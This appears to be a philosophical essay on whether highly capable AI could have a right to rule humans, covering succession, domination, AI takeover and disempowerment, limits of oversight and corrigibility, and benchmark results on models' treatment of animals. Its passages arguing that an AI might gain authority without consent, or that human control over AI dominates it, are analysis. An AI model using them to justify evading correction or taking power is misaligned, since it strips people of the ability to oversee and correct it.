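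In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), the American bioethicist James Hughes accepts gradual enhancement that democracies regulate and share out fairly, but rejects the creation of completely alien machine minds. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. Agar had argued in 2010 that radically enhanced humans would form a hostile ruling class with interests of their own. Hughes thinks this describes superintelligent machines much better than it describes enhanced humans.

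Hughes proposes a "conservative immigration policy" under which machines could gain legal status as their values and conduct earned people's trust. He thinks new members of a moral community must be willing to live with existing members in rough equality, and he points out that welcoming a newcomer does not require letting it murder or subjugate those already there.

His distinction between enhancement and replacement may be hard to maintain. A long series of small changes could produce beings as unlike present humans as any machine, while an AI trained on human writing might be less alien than he expects. But gradual change has an advantage wherever it leads, because people can stop or change course after each step. If a company releases an AI that takes control within a week, people may have no chance to object.

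### Imposing a better future

If a successionist could prove that a world of AIs would contain better lives and far more of them, this would show which future was more valuable, but not that anyone was entitled to bring that future about against the wishes of people alive now. Similarly, most people think a surgeon may not take one healthy visitor's organs to save five patients, even if five survivors are better than one.

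Shiller accepts a limit of this kind, writing that his thesis does not justify forcing replacement on people and that they may have a right to choose biological children. But respecting that right would make his proposal very hard to carry out. If 99 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people gave up having children and the other 1 percent had enough to replace themselves, there would still be about 83 million humans, and a successionist who respected their choice would have to let humanity continue.

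A vote would not remove the difficulty. If 60 percent of people voted for human extinction, they could choose not to have children, but they would not be entitled to sterilise the other 40 percent. An AI company has an even weaker claim to make the decision, since nobody outside it has authorised it to. Sutton remarked to Patel that most people already have little say over who controls nuclear weapons or states. He may be right, but people who have too little say have not, for that reason, agreed to give up the rest.

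A strict utilitarian would say that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. On that view, the surgeon should take the organs if nobody would find out and there were no other bad effects. A strict utilitarian could consistently support forced replacement, but would have to reject a limit on what people may do to each other that Shiller keeps.

People have often cleared land of its animals on the ground that farms and towns would do more good there. Successionists reason the same way when they argue that more capable AI should replace humans. Defenders of human rule may be tempted to reject this reasoning only when humans would be replaced. People can refuse to give up their place, which may explain why replacing them requires their consent. But a deer also has a life to lose, and its inability to object does not make it replaceable.

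## Whether greater ability gives a right to rule

Even if AI turns out as Adelstein hopes, more virtuous than people and better at making decisions than any government or electorate, it might still have no right to make those decisions. The question also applies to humans as rulers, because people who defend human power over sheep often point out that humans understand much more than sheep do.

Everyday life offers examples on both sides. A passenger in a storm does what the captain says, largely because the captain knows the sea. But a neighbour who knows more about money than she does has no right to take over her bank account.

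### Raz's service conception

The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is the best-known case for basing authority on ability. An authority is legitimate, on this view, when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that it must meet:

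- Normal justification: the subject would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority's directives guide her than if she did not.
- Independence: on the matter in question, acting in line with those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

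A hiker must choose between two slopes, one of which is about to avalanche. On her own she picks the safe slope 90 percent of the time, while the local ranger picks it 99 percent of the time. She already has reason to stay alive, the ranger's orders aim to keep her alive, and her survival matters more than her freedom to pick a slope. On Raz's view, the ranger therefore has authority over which slope she takes.

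Raz adds that a directive should replace the subject's own weighing of the reasons, not count as one more reason. If the hiker obeyed the ranger only when she agreed with him, she would go where she would have gone anyway and still be right only 90 percent of the time.

The ranger does not gain authority over whom other people marry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man named Alf than he would. It may still be better for Alf to choose. Authority of this kind also varies from person to person, so an expert on avalanches might have no duty to obey the ranger. Raz therefore doubts that any state has all the authority it claims.

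An AI could meet these conditions on many matters. If its fishing quotas left more fish and fewer bankrupt crews than any ministry's quotas did, it would have authority over fishing. It might do equally well with taxes, medicines and air traffic, and so acquire wide authority, one subject at a time, without anybody's consent. But it would have to use that authority to help people act on the reasons they already have, not to pursue goals of its own. Raz's argument therefore gives successionists little help, unless people already have good reason to make way for AI, as Shiller thinks they would.

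*The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues for rule by the able on a different ground. It holds that citizens have a right that only competent people exercise power over them, and would restrict the vote accordingly. Someone could argue on the same ground that a very competent AI should replace the voters. But a right to a competent ruler does not determine which competent ruler it should be, just as a patient's right to a competent surgeon does not give the best surgeon in the country a right to operate on her.

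The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz. A client might do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but she does not owe the adviser obedience. Raz replied that his theory explains how someone comes to have a duty, and that this duty need not be owed to whoever gave the order. This reply answers the objection but gives up part of what people usually mean by a right to rule. On this view, an AI could put people under a duty without having any claim to their obedience.

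Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, imagines that the Nazis ask their opponent George to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because anyone else would run it better. By following their orders he slows production, so he acts on his own reasons more effectively than he would by refusing. The case seems to satisfy the normal justification condition, though hardly anyone would say that the Nazis have authority over George. The dependence condition may exclude it, since the Nazis do not base their orders on George's reasons.

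A well-meaning dictator could meet that condition too. *The Limits of Razian Authority* takes more seriously the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's test cannot rule out the legitimacy of rational, expert dictators. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If he is right, a ruler who made sounder decisions could still lack a source of authority that a democracy has.

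Raz also wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority. Kirby thinks that this conflicts with Raz's view that governments may promote what is truly good, and that Raz must give up one of them.

The choice matters for AI because people might be unable to check an AI whose plans took a century to work, whereas they can check the ranger's record by counting avalanches. If authority must be knowable, this AI would have none, however good its plans were. If authority need not be knowable, people could have a duty to obey an AI that they had no good reason to trust and could not tell from a fraud.

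### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other ground. Estlund says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

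He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the view that one race should rule the others, do not qualify, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, and this doubt would count against forcing them to live by Catholic doctrine. Likewise, reasonable people could doubt that an AI knew best about justice, even if it did.

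Estlund defends democracy by comparing it with a jury. A jailer must not free a prisoner whom a jury has convicted after a fair trial, even if the verdict was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because juries are right more often than a coin toss would be. Estlund argues that democracy also does better than chance, and that it does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. Democracy can therefore have authority even if an AI would make fewer mistakes.

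Some democrats would prefer to deny that an AI could be wiser than the public as a whole. They can appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, which shows that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each has a slightly better than even chance of being right. Estlund overstates the effect when he describes 1,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time as almost certain to reach the right answer. Their chance is about 73 percent, and it rises to about 98 percent with 10,000 such voters.

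Estlund does not rely on the theorem, because voters who share a prejudice may be right less often than a coin toss. Aristotle also thought that a group usually judges better than its wisest member. But Estlund points out in *Why Not Epistocracy* that Aristotle allowed for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing, and thought that this person ought to rule. A sufficiently capable AI would fit Aristotle's description better than any human has.

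In the same essay, Estlund argues that educated people might have biases that cancel out the benefits of their education, so others can reasonably refuse to give them extra votes. This worry also applies to AI, since an AI that was excellent at economics might have a bias from its training that neither its makers nor the public had noticed.

Such doubts could weaken with time. Suppose an AI had been right for fifty years on every question people could check. Estlund's theory might then support giving it authority, because he thinks people can be under an authority they never accepted if refusing it would have been wrong. Refusing might well be wrong if the AI could prevent famines and wars. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also argues that Estlund does not rule out every argument for rule by those who know best.

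Estlund could answer that a good record on famines does not show whose view of justice is correct. People who accept all of an AI's forecasts might still disagree about how much the living should give up for their grandchildren. His objection is therefore much stronger where people disagree about values than where they disagree about facts.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl attacked the same idea under the name of guardianship, first in a book on the control of nuclear weapons and again in *Democracy and its critics* (1989). In an essay drawn from the earlier book, Dahl explains that guardians would need to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it and be willing to pursue it. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes three arguments to him:

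- Ordinary people know as much about moral truth as any elite does.
- An elite that knew the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled it.
- Only the people themselves could determine who belongs to the elite.

Shaveko rejects all three, because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. AI adds a new difficulty for Dahl's argument. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge Dahl thought no group of humans could have.

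His worries about motive and selection would remain, since an AI could be clever without being willing to serve the public. Selection might even be harder than with human guardians. If three companies each offered an AI as the wisest, voters would have to judge between AIs that all understood more than the voters themselves.

### The pets of kind owners

The republican objection to domination would apply even to a ruler whom everyone knew to be wise and kind. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, holds that one person dominates another to the extent that she can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A government that taxes people need not dominate them, provided they can effectively contest the tax.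 Because the definition does not depend on ability, a ruler who is more able than her subjects can still dominate them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this account to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have responded by asking how to make AI friendly, but Sparrow answers that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

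Sparrow thinks that people under a kind superintelligence would have to keep pleasing it, much as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. Worrying about how the superintelligence might respond would make it hard for people to plan. They would also fail Pettit's eyeball test of freedom, which requires that citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if people can stop its use when the ruler fails to convince them. In the literature he criticises, a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it. Even if such an AI asked people what they wanted and did it, they would not be free, because they could not stop it if it decided to do something else.

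Sparrow admits that an AI that could never want to harm people pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He distinguishes an AI that will never in fact want to harm anyone from one whose design makes it unable to want this. In his view, people living under the first kind are still dominated, because it could harm them if it wanted to, and only the second kind would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that an AI limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, even if that idea was wrong.

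This distinction is hard to maintain. An AI that cannot want to do harm might still have the power to do it, so "it could if it wanted to" may be true of both. And if a ruler's fixed character is enough to make people free, republicans must be less confident that a slave whose gentle master cannot change is unfree.

A better question would be who controls the AI's motives. An AI whose motives the public could inspect and change would be more like a constitution than a master. But if a company had fixed those motives and nobody else could change them, everyone else would be bound by the company's past decisions.

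Sparrow also allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. Someone dying of a disease that only the AI could cure might well agree. But the benefits would have to be spectacular, and one person's agreement would not bind everyone else.

His argument seems to condemn human rule over animals as well. He writes that "to be a pet is to be enslaved", though his concern is for humanity, not dogs. Pettit's definition fits a dog fairly well, since its owner can decide as she pleases where it goes and when it eats, and the dog can resist her decisions but has no way to appeal them. If unchecked power is wrong in itself, keeping a well-loved dog is wrong and keeping hens in cages is much worse.

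A dog's status can lead to its death even if, as a dog owner could reply, the dog does not mind that status. As far as anyone knows, a dog does not make long-term plans and worry that its owner will disrupt them. Dogs also readily look their owners in the eye, so the eyeball test does not help here. But a kind owner may stop being kind, and in many places an owner who grows tired of a healthy dog can legally have it put down.

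Republicans therefore have good reason to want checks like Austria's on owners' power, but less reason to want dogs released, since most would do badly on their own. If Sparrow replied that unchecked power is wrong only over beings who can govern themselves, his argument would depend on a threshold level of reason. He would then need to explain why humans would stay above that threshold however capable AI became.

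### Three relations compared

Raz, Estlund, Dahl and Pettit wrote about humans governing other humans, so their tests fit some other relations poorly.

| Test | Humans over animals | AI over humans | Humans over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz: would subjects act better on their own reasons by obeying? | Does not fit: animals cannot follow directives as reasons | Yes on some matters, if people can check the AI's record | Yes where humans know more, such as about their own wishes |
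| Estlund: could every qualified point of view accept this ruler? | Does not fit: animals have no view about who should rule | No, while reasonable people doubt that the AI knows best | No, if AI is a moral agent with a reasonable objection |
| Dahl: do the rulers have the knowledge and the will, and who chose them? | Often the knowledge, less often the will; humans chose themselves | Perhaps the knowledge; the will is hard to check | Less of the knowledge as AI improves |
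| Pettit: can the subjects contest the ruler's power? | No, though human proxies may do it for them | No, if the AI can defeat any attempt to stop it | No, if AI has interests and humans may delete it at will |

A dog that stops at the kerb on command does better than one that chases a squirrel into traffic. But the dog is responding to its training and does not take the command as a reason that replaces its own judgement about the road. The closest question that makes sense for animals is whether their lives go better when humans decide for them, which is how we would judge a trustee. By that test, greater ability would justify looking after animals but not using them.

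Raz's test fits AI much better, if AI can understand reasons and act on them. Human authority would shrink as AI got better at this, but would not disappear. For instance, an AI redecorating someone's kitchen has reason to follow her taste, and she knows her taste best. Raz's independence condition also protects choices that people should make for themselves even if they make them badly. It protects her choice of a husband, but gives her no authority over what two AI systems do with their own time.

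Estlund's test can protect humans from an AI that claims to know best, because humans can object. It gives animals no protection, since they cannot. Pettit's test comes closest to treating hens and humans alike, but it also creates a problem for people who want to keep AI under control. If an AI has interests of its own, humans who can delete or retrain it as they please dominate it. Sparrow accepts that there is "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". (Humans might still be justified in controlling AI for a time, for reasons other than ability.)

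### What people would lose

Even a wise and generous AI ruler might take something from people. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power over others, which is the ability to make them do things, from the power to do things oneself. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and so can do more, but her patients can do more as well. So AI could become very powerful without making humans any weaker. Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could nevertheless lose power:

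- Domination, in his sense, is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides how the players train does not dominate them, because they consent and he does it for their benefit.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food and shelter or making friends.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over how civilisation develops.

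The benevolent superintelligence Sparrow describes need not incapacitate anyone, and it might cure so many diseases that people could do far more than they can now. But nothing would guarantee that they kept these benefits, and if the superintelligence made all the major decisions, humanity would also be disenfranchised.

People could also be disenfranchised without any interference in their daily lives. Bales imagines that humans keep the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and run it without human involvement. He adds in a note that this might be just if the AI systems had moral status and their greater influence came from their numbers. Even then, it would not follow that people should create such systems.

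Bales defines domination as illegitimate power, so whether a very able AI would dominate people depends on whether ability gives a right to rule. If it did, the AI's power might be legitimate, but people would still have lost their say over the future. Someone who thinks AI is entitled to govern should therefore still count disenfranchisement as a loss.

Other animals have never had a say in civilisation, so humans could not have taken it from them. But humans have incapacitated many animals, for example by caging hens and by turning the forests where wolves lived into wheat fields.

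Bales thinks the evidence that AI would disempower people so radically is speculative. Such disempowerment would probably require AI systems with goals that had no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible for ever. An AI that wanted to control people for their labour would also have to be in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control them but not so strong that their work was useless to it. A stronger AI might ignore people, though it could still harm them by taking resources they needed.

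### Rost's six tests

Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately hold even a limited public office. Under a constitution, the AI would do one job, such as checking whether states were keeping a treaty. Humans could suspend or dissolve the office and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes the AI sincerely tries to do its job. The office must pass six tests.

| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
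|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system can survive its failure | Fails, but better design might help |
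| Accountability | Others can make it explain itself and can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because the AI's job would tend to grow. Legislatures would hand more work to an AI that did its work well, emergencies would push it beyond its mandate, and the limits of that mandate would be vague to begin with. Rost thinks independent reviewers could help enforce the limits. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system, so Rost suggests several AI systems that check one another.

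In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have solved that problem, but publishing an AI's reasoning would not make its rule more legitimate if no human could follow it. Pettit's remedy for domination, which is to give citizens better ways to contest decisions, would also fail if they could not tell which decisions to contest.

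Rost's most original claim is that a large gap in ability would make several safeguards fail together. A central bank publishes its minutes, answers questions from legislators and has leaders whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are uninformative, the other two checks still work. But all three checks rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance. If an AI were so far ahead of its overseers that they could not judge its work, all three kinds of check would weaken at once.

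This is plausible, but partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work. It is unclear how often AI would create such a gap. People can often check an answer they could never have found themselves, such as a finished sudoku, but it is harder to check a policy whose effects will take fifty years to appear.

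Rost considers the objection that a ruler whom nobody could understand was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. But humans run all of those institutions, so the mixed results do not show that a superintelligent AI could pass. Rost also treats failure on any one test as enough to reject a proposal, but accepts that existing institutions do not fully pass all six. The paper examines each existing institution mainly under one test, which is weak evidence that the tests normally work independently of each other.

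Rost also overstates how new the problem is by calling superintelligence the first case to break the assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Human rule over animals and the care of very young children have always broken it. A hen cannot understand the reasons for a rule about cages. Where the law protects hens or small children at all, it relies on other capable adults to check whoever has power over them.

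Rost's proposal to have AI systems check one another would protect humans in the way the ombudsperson protects Austrian hens. If one system abused its office, people would depend on another to notice and stop it. This could work well for a long time. But if the systems stopped providing this protection, people might be no more able than the hens to replace them.

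## Whether there is a moral standard beyond human values

Anyone who says that an AI would govern better than people needs a standard for judging both. If the standard is what humans value, the most an AI could do is serve those values better than humans do. If humans can be wrong about the standard itself, an AI might understand it better than they do.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. On this view, slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even though most free Athenians accepted it, much as the Earth was round when people thought it was flat. Moral anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Many of them think that what is good or bad depends on what somebody cares about. An anti-realist can still hate slavery and fight it, but she does not think that a slaveholder who still defended slavery after full reflection must have made a mistake like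 an error in arithmetic.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realism gives people their best reason to listen to a wiser AI. In a 2024 Stanford lecture on his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people expect advanced alien civilisations to agree with humans about mathematics. If ethics were like that, a mind that reasoned better than people might find moral truths they had missed, such as how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a cheaper egg. Realism doesn't guarantee that these truths would favour humans.

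According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander has written that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. But his condition includes benevolence, which may not come with intelligence.

Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a chess program, which will not decide one day to help the meek, however good it gets at chess. He pictures a mind's values as something that sorts situations into types and is connected to whatever drives the mind's behaviour. An engineer could connect any type of situation the mind can recognise to that drive. So a mind could be excellent at recognising wrongdoing without anything in it steering it away from doing wrong. Confidence tricksters, for example, often understand very well how their victims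 will feel and cheat them anyway.

Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it. If they are right, a machine that predicted every moral verdict but felt no such reluctance would not be making moral judgements. This changes how we should describe the machine, but doesn't make it any safer.

People would also have to tell a moral discovery from a mistake. If an AI said that humans should give up the Earth, it might have found a moral truth, or it might just want the Earth for itself. Even if it were right, it would still need some authority to act on its discovery, which is the point of Estlund's question to the expert.

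### If there are none

A stock example in writing about AI is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith uses it to explain why, if anti-realism is true, reflection need not lead different minds to the same values. A human who thinks hard about her values might ask whether she should care less about strangers who live far away, while the machine might ask whether an oddly bent piece of wire counts as a paperclip. Both could reason perfectly and still want completely different things.

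On this view, someone who prefers human values to a machine's is in one sense only backing her own side, since there is no neutral position from which to rank her values higher. Williams said much the same about cosmic importance. But not all human values favour humans. A woman who campaigns to get hens out of cages acts on a human value, even though it leaves humans somewhat worse off. If she prefers a kind world to a world of paperclips, her reason is what kindness does for those who receive it, not that kindness is a human value.

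Anti-realism also weakens the case for succession, because if it is true, no independent fact makes a future run by AI better. But it gives humans no right to rule either. If "these are my values" were enough to justify taking control of the future, it would justify the paperclip machine taking control too. Carlsmith thinks it can seem tyrannical to make everyone who comes later share your values when those values have no authority beyond being yours.

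### Hanson's charge

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of those who are different. After more than a dozen conversations with people on various sides of the debate, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) that the best single explanation of their disagreement was that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". To "other" someone is to treat them as alien and threatening because they are not one of us.

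Hanson's evidence is that people who feel partial to humans also tend to expect AI systems to be selfish, deceptive, much alike and good at organising a revolt. They tend to think that goodwill keeps the peace among humans, whereas Hanson credits law and competition. He thinks partiality explains this otherwise puzzling combination of beliefs, as it does when people favour their own race or nation. But someone who had good evidence that AI was dangerous would hold many of the same beliefs, and might come to feel partial to humans as a result. Hanson accepts that the beliefs and the partiality influence each other, which makes his diagnosis less damaging to the people who hold them.

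In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he blames the fear partly on prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly on fear of change. He explains the second part in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), where he argues from three assumptions:

1. Human culture can take very different forms.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
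3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as 500 years do now. People born ten years apart might then differ as much as Martin Luther and someone alive today. Hanson infers that even without AI, humans would soon have descendants who did not share their values, were more powerful and might take their property or their lives. He asks why anyone should fear AI descendants more. (The third assumption is hard to believe without AI, which is the likeliest cause of such a speed-up.)

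In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation between the AI researcher Katja Grace and Hanson. Grace said it would be bad if most of the distant future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson asked whether she feared faster change or a different kind of change.

### Differences that justify fear

Carlsmith answers Hanson in several of his essays. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he argues that some differences are good reasons to be afraid. If most people dislike murder and Bob doesn't, his neighbours can try to keep him away from power without being bigots. He adds that the people most worried about AI are generally happy to care about AI systems' welfare and don't mind that the systems are made of silicon.

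Hanson has to show that AI systems will not be more dangerous than future humans. He expects companies to build AI to fit into human jobs, and expects law and competition to restrain it as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly. An AI that can do an accountant's job need not have an accountant's values, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AI systems have most of the power to enforce or break them. A reader of the essay replied that Hanson also argues that AI systems may not unite against humans, just as clever people have never formed an army to fight everyone else, though they could perhaps win.

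Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about future humans more troubling, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much values change. But if future humans would make a world that people today would find worthless even after full reflection, that is a reason to worry about future humans as well, not to stop worrying about AI.

Hanson points out that his readers are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and that creatures who loved causing suffering would be glad nobody had stopped them from existing. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad of this on reflection. If good arguments would have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend changes in values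 this way, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on them.

### Distrust of other humans

Carlsmith next answers that the usual reasons for distrusting AI apply to people too. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so a future missing just one important human value could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for example, a mind might replay one perfect experience forever. Someone with slightly wrong values could do little harm with ordinary powers, but might do enormous harm if they could rearrange the whole universe. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then head in opposite directions.

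In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be content with the endlessly repeated experience, or with a blissful life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future about as thoroughly as the paperclip machine would. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each ruin the future by the other's standard. Someone who followed this reasoning to the end would trust nobody but herself, and would not trust even her later self if a good book changed her mind.

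Carlsmith does not go that far, and thinks plenty of humans would do much better than paperclips. But few people would look safe if judged by whether they could be trusted with the whole universe. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. This argument also applies to humans, since natural selection produced them.

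Human disagreement about values is a problem for anyone who thinks humans should control the future because only humans have human values. A future that followed the values of one company's founders might horrify everyone else. It may also be unnecessary for everyone with power to share the same values. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

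### Living with different values

People already have ways of living with others whose values they do not share. Carlsmith says in *Being nicer than Clippy* that these are part of human ethics and should guide how humans deal with AI. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip machine.) He imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their back yards. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors, but would not tolerate someone who tortured children in his back yard.

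Carlsmith thinks people often confuse the fear that AI will kill them, steal from them or overthrow their governments with the fear that it will want to use the world's resources for something they find pointless. The first kind of act would justify using force in self-defense. To illustrate the second, suppose a group of paperclip lovers acquires most of the universe through hard, skilled and honest work, while everyone else still has plenty of room. Carlsmith would think this a catastrophic waste, but he would compare it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to an invasion.

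Carlsmith thinks AI systems should have some share of power. Yudkowsky's proposal for working out what humanity would want if it were wiser begins with the wishes of all humans. Carlsmith argues that if people already share the world with AI systems that matter morally, the reasons for including every human probably apply to those systems too. He doesn't think having different values is enough to exclude them, since humans' values also differ.

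This ethic does not make protection depend on strength. In an example Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky, a man is trapped in a computer that belongs to extremely slow-moving aliens, and he could kill them all as he escaped. Carlsmith thinks a nice person would spare the aliens because they do not want to die, even though they could not punish him. Gauthier's bargainers would not treat the aliens' wish to live as a reason to spare them.

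Tolerance depends partly on how the other side behaves. A liberal leaves the paperclip lovers alone and expects the same in return, and she may use force if they break in. People lose some of their protection by breaking in, whether they are strong or weak, and a weak hermit who harms nobody keeps his. It would be unfair to demand the same restraint from a fox or a toddler, since neither can understand property. Carlsmith leaves open whether wild animals have rights to their territory. If they do, humans have trespassed on a vast scale.

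Tolerance also has practical benefits, such as avoiding losses from fighting. Carlsmith admits that these benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks there may be a period when humans and AI systems are close enough in power for tolerance to benefit both. After that, humans would have to hope that the AI systems valued tolerance for its own sake. An AI that had all the power and did not care about boundaries would ignore them, and if anti-realism is true, that might not be a mistake.

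Existing boundaries are also partly the result of force. Humans claim nearly all the useful land on Earth, and got much of it by driving other animals out. A rule requiring everyone to respect existing property would protect those gains, while AI systems that arrived later would start with nothing. Carlsmith does not claim that his ethic is neutral, and says that people have not settled when something comes to belong to someone. Respect for boundaries gives humans a reason not to take more by force, but it does not show that they are entitled to everything they have already taken.

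### How language models treat animals

Nobody can yet observe an AI that dominates humans as humans dominate pigs, but researchers have tested how language models judge statements about animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements, such as one praising a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They classed statements about fur as wrong more often (49 percent) than statements about meat (28 percent), a pattern similar to Western opinion.

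Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models the dilemma of the two sinking boats. The models nearly always saved one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults showed in the original study. But when choosing between a sick human and an equally intelligent sick chimpanzee, all seven were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five favoured it and two stayed neutral, whereas people in an earlier study still favoured the human.

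These models may therefore give more weight to intelligence than to species. An AI that kept this priority might put humans second to anything more intelligent, including itself. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models may have given weight to intelligence because the chimpanzee dilemmas emphasised it. The tests were probably also in the models' training data.

Two later studies tested how models behave. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Each model made 156 choices across 13 scenarios, each presented with different prices, ratings and orderings. A model that chose at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the worst two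 19 percent. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about animals, avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

The researchers wrote the harmful option to be the best match for the request, so scores below 65 percent do not show that the models preferred to harm animals. A human travel agent may well also suggest a bullfight to a customer in Seville who wants an authentic local spectacle.

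In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm, making 7,201 decisions in all. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used two units of fuel out of about 200. In one version, the instructions listed crops, teamwork and an undefined "morality" as factors in the model's score. The other version left morality out.

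| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

(The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 percent when the instructions mentioned morality, but its other run was not comparable.) All nine avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Most could work out that a moral driver would spare a pig, but hardly ever spared one unless the instructions mentioned morality. This looks like a small case of knowing what is moral without caring about it, although several models described the task as a game and may still care about real pigs.

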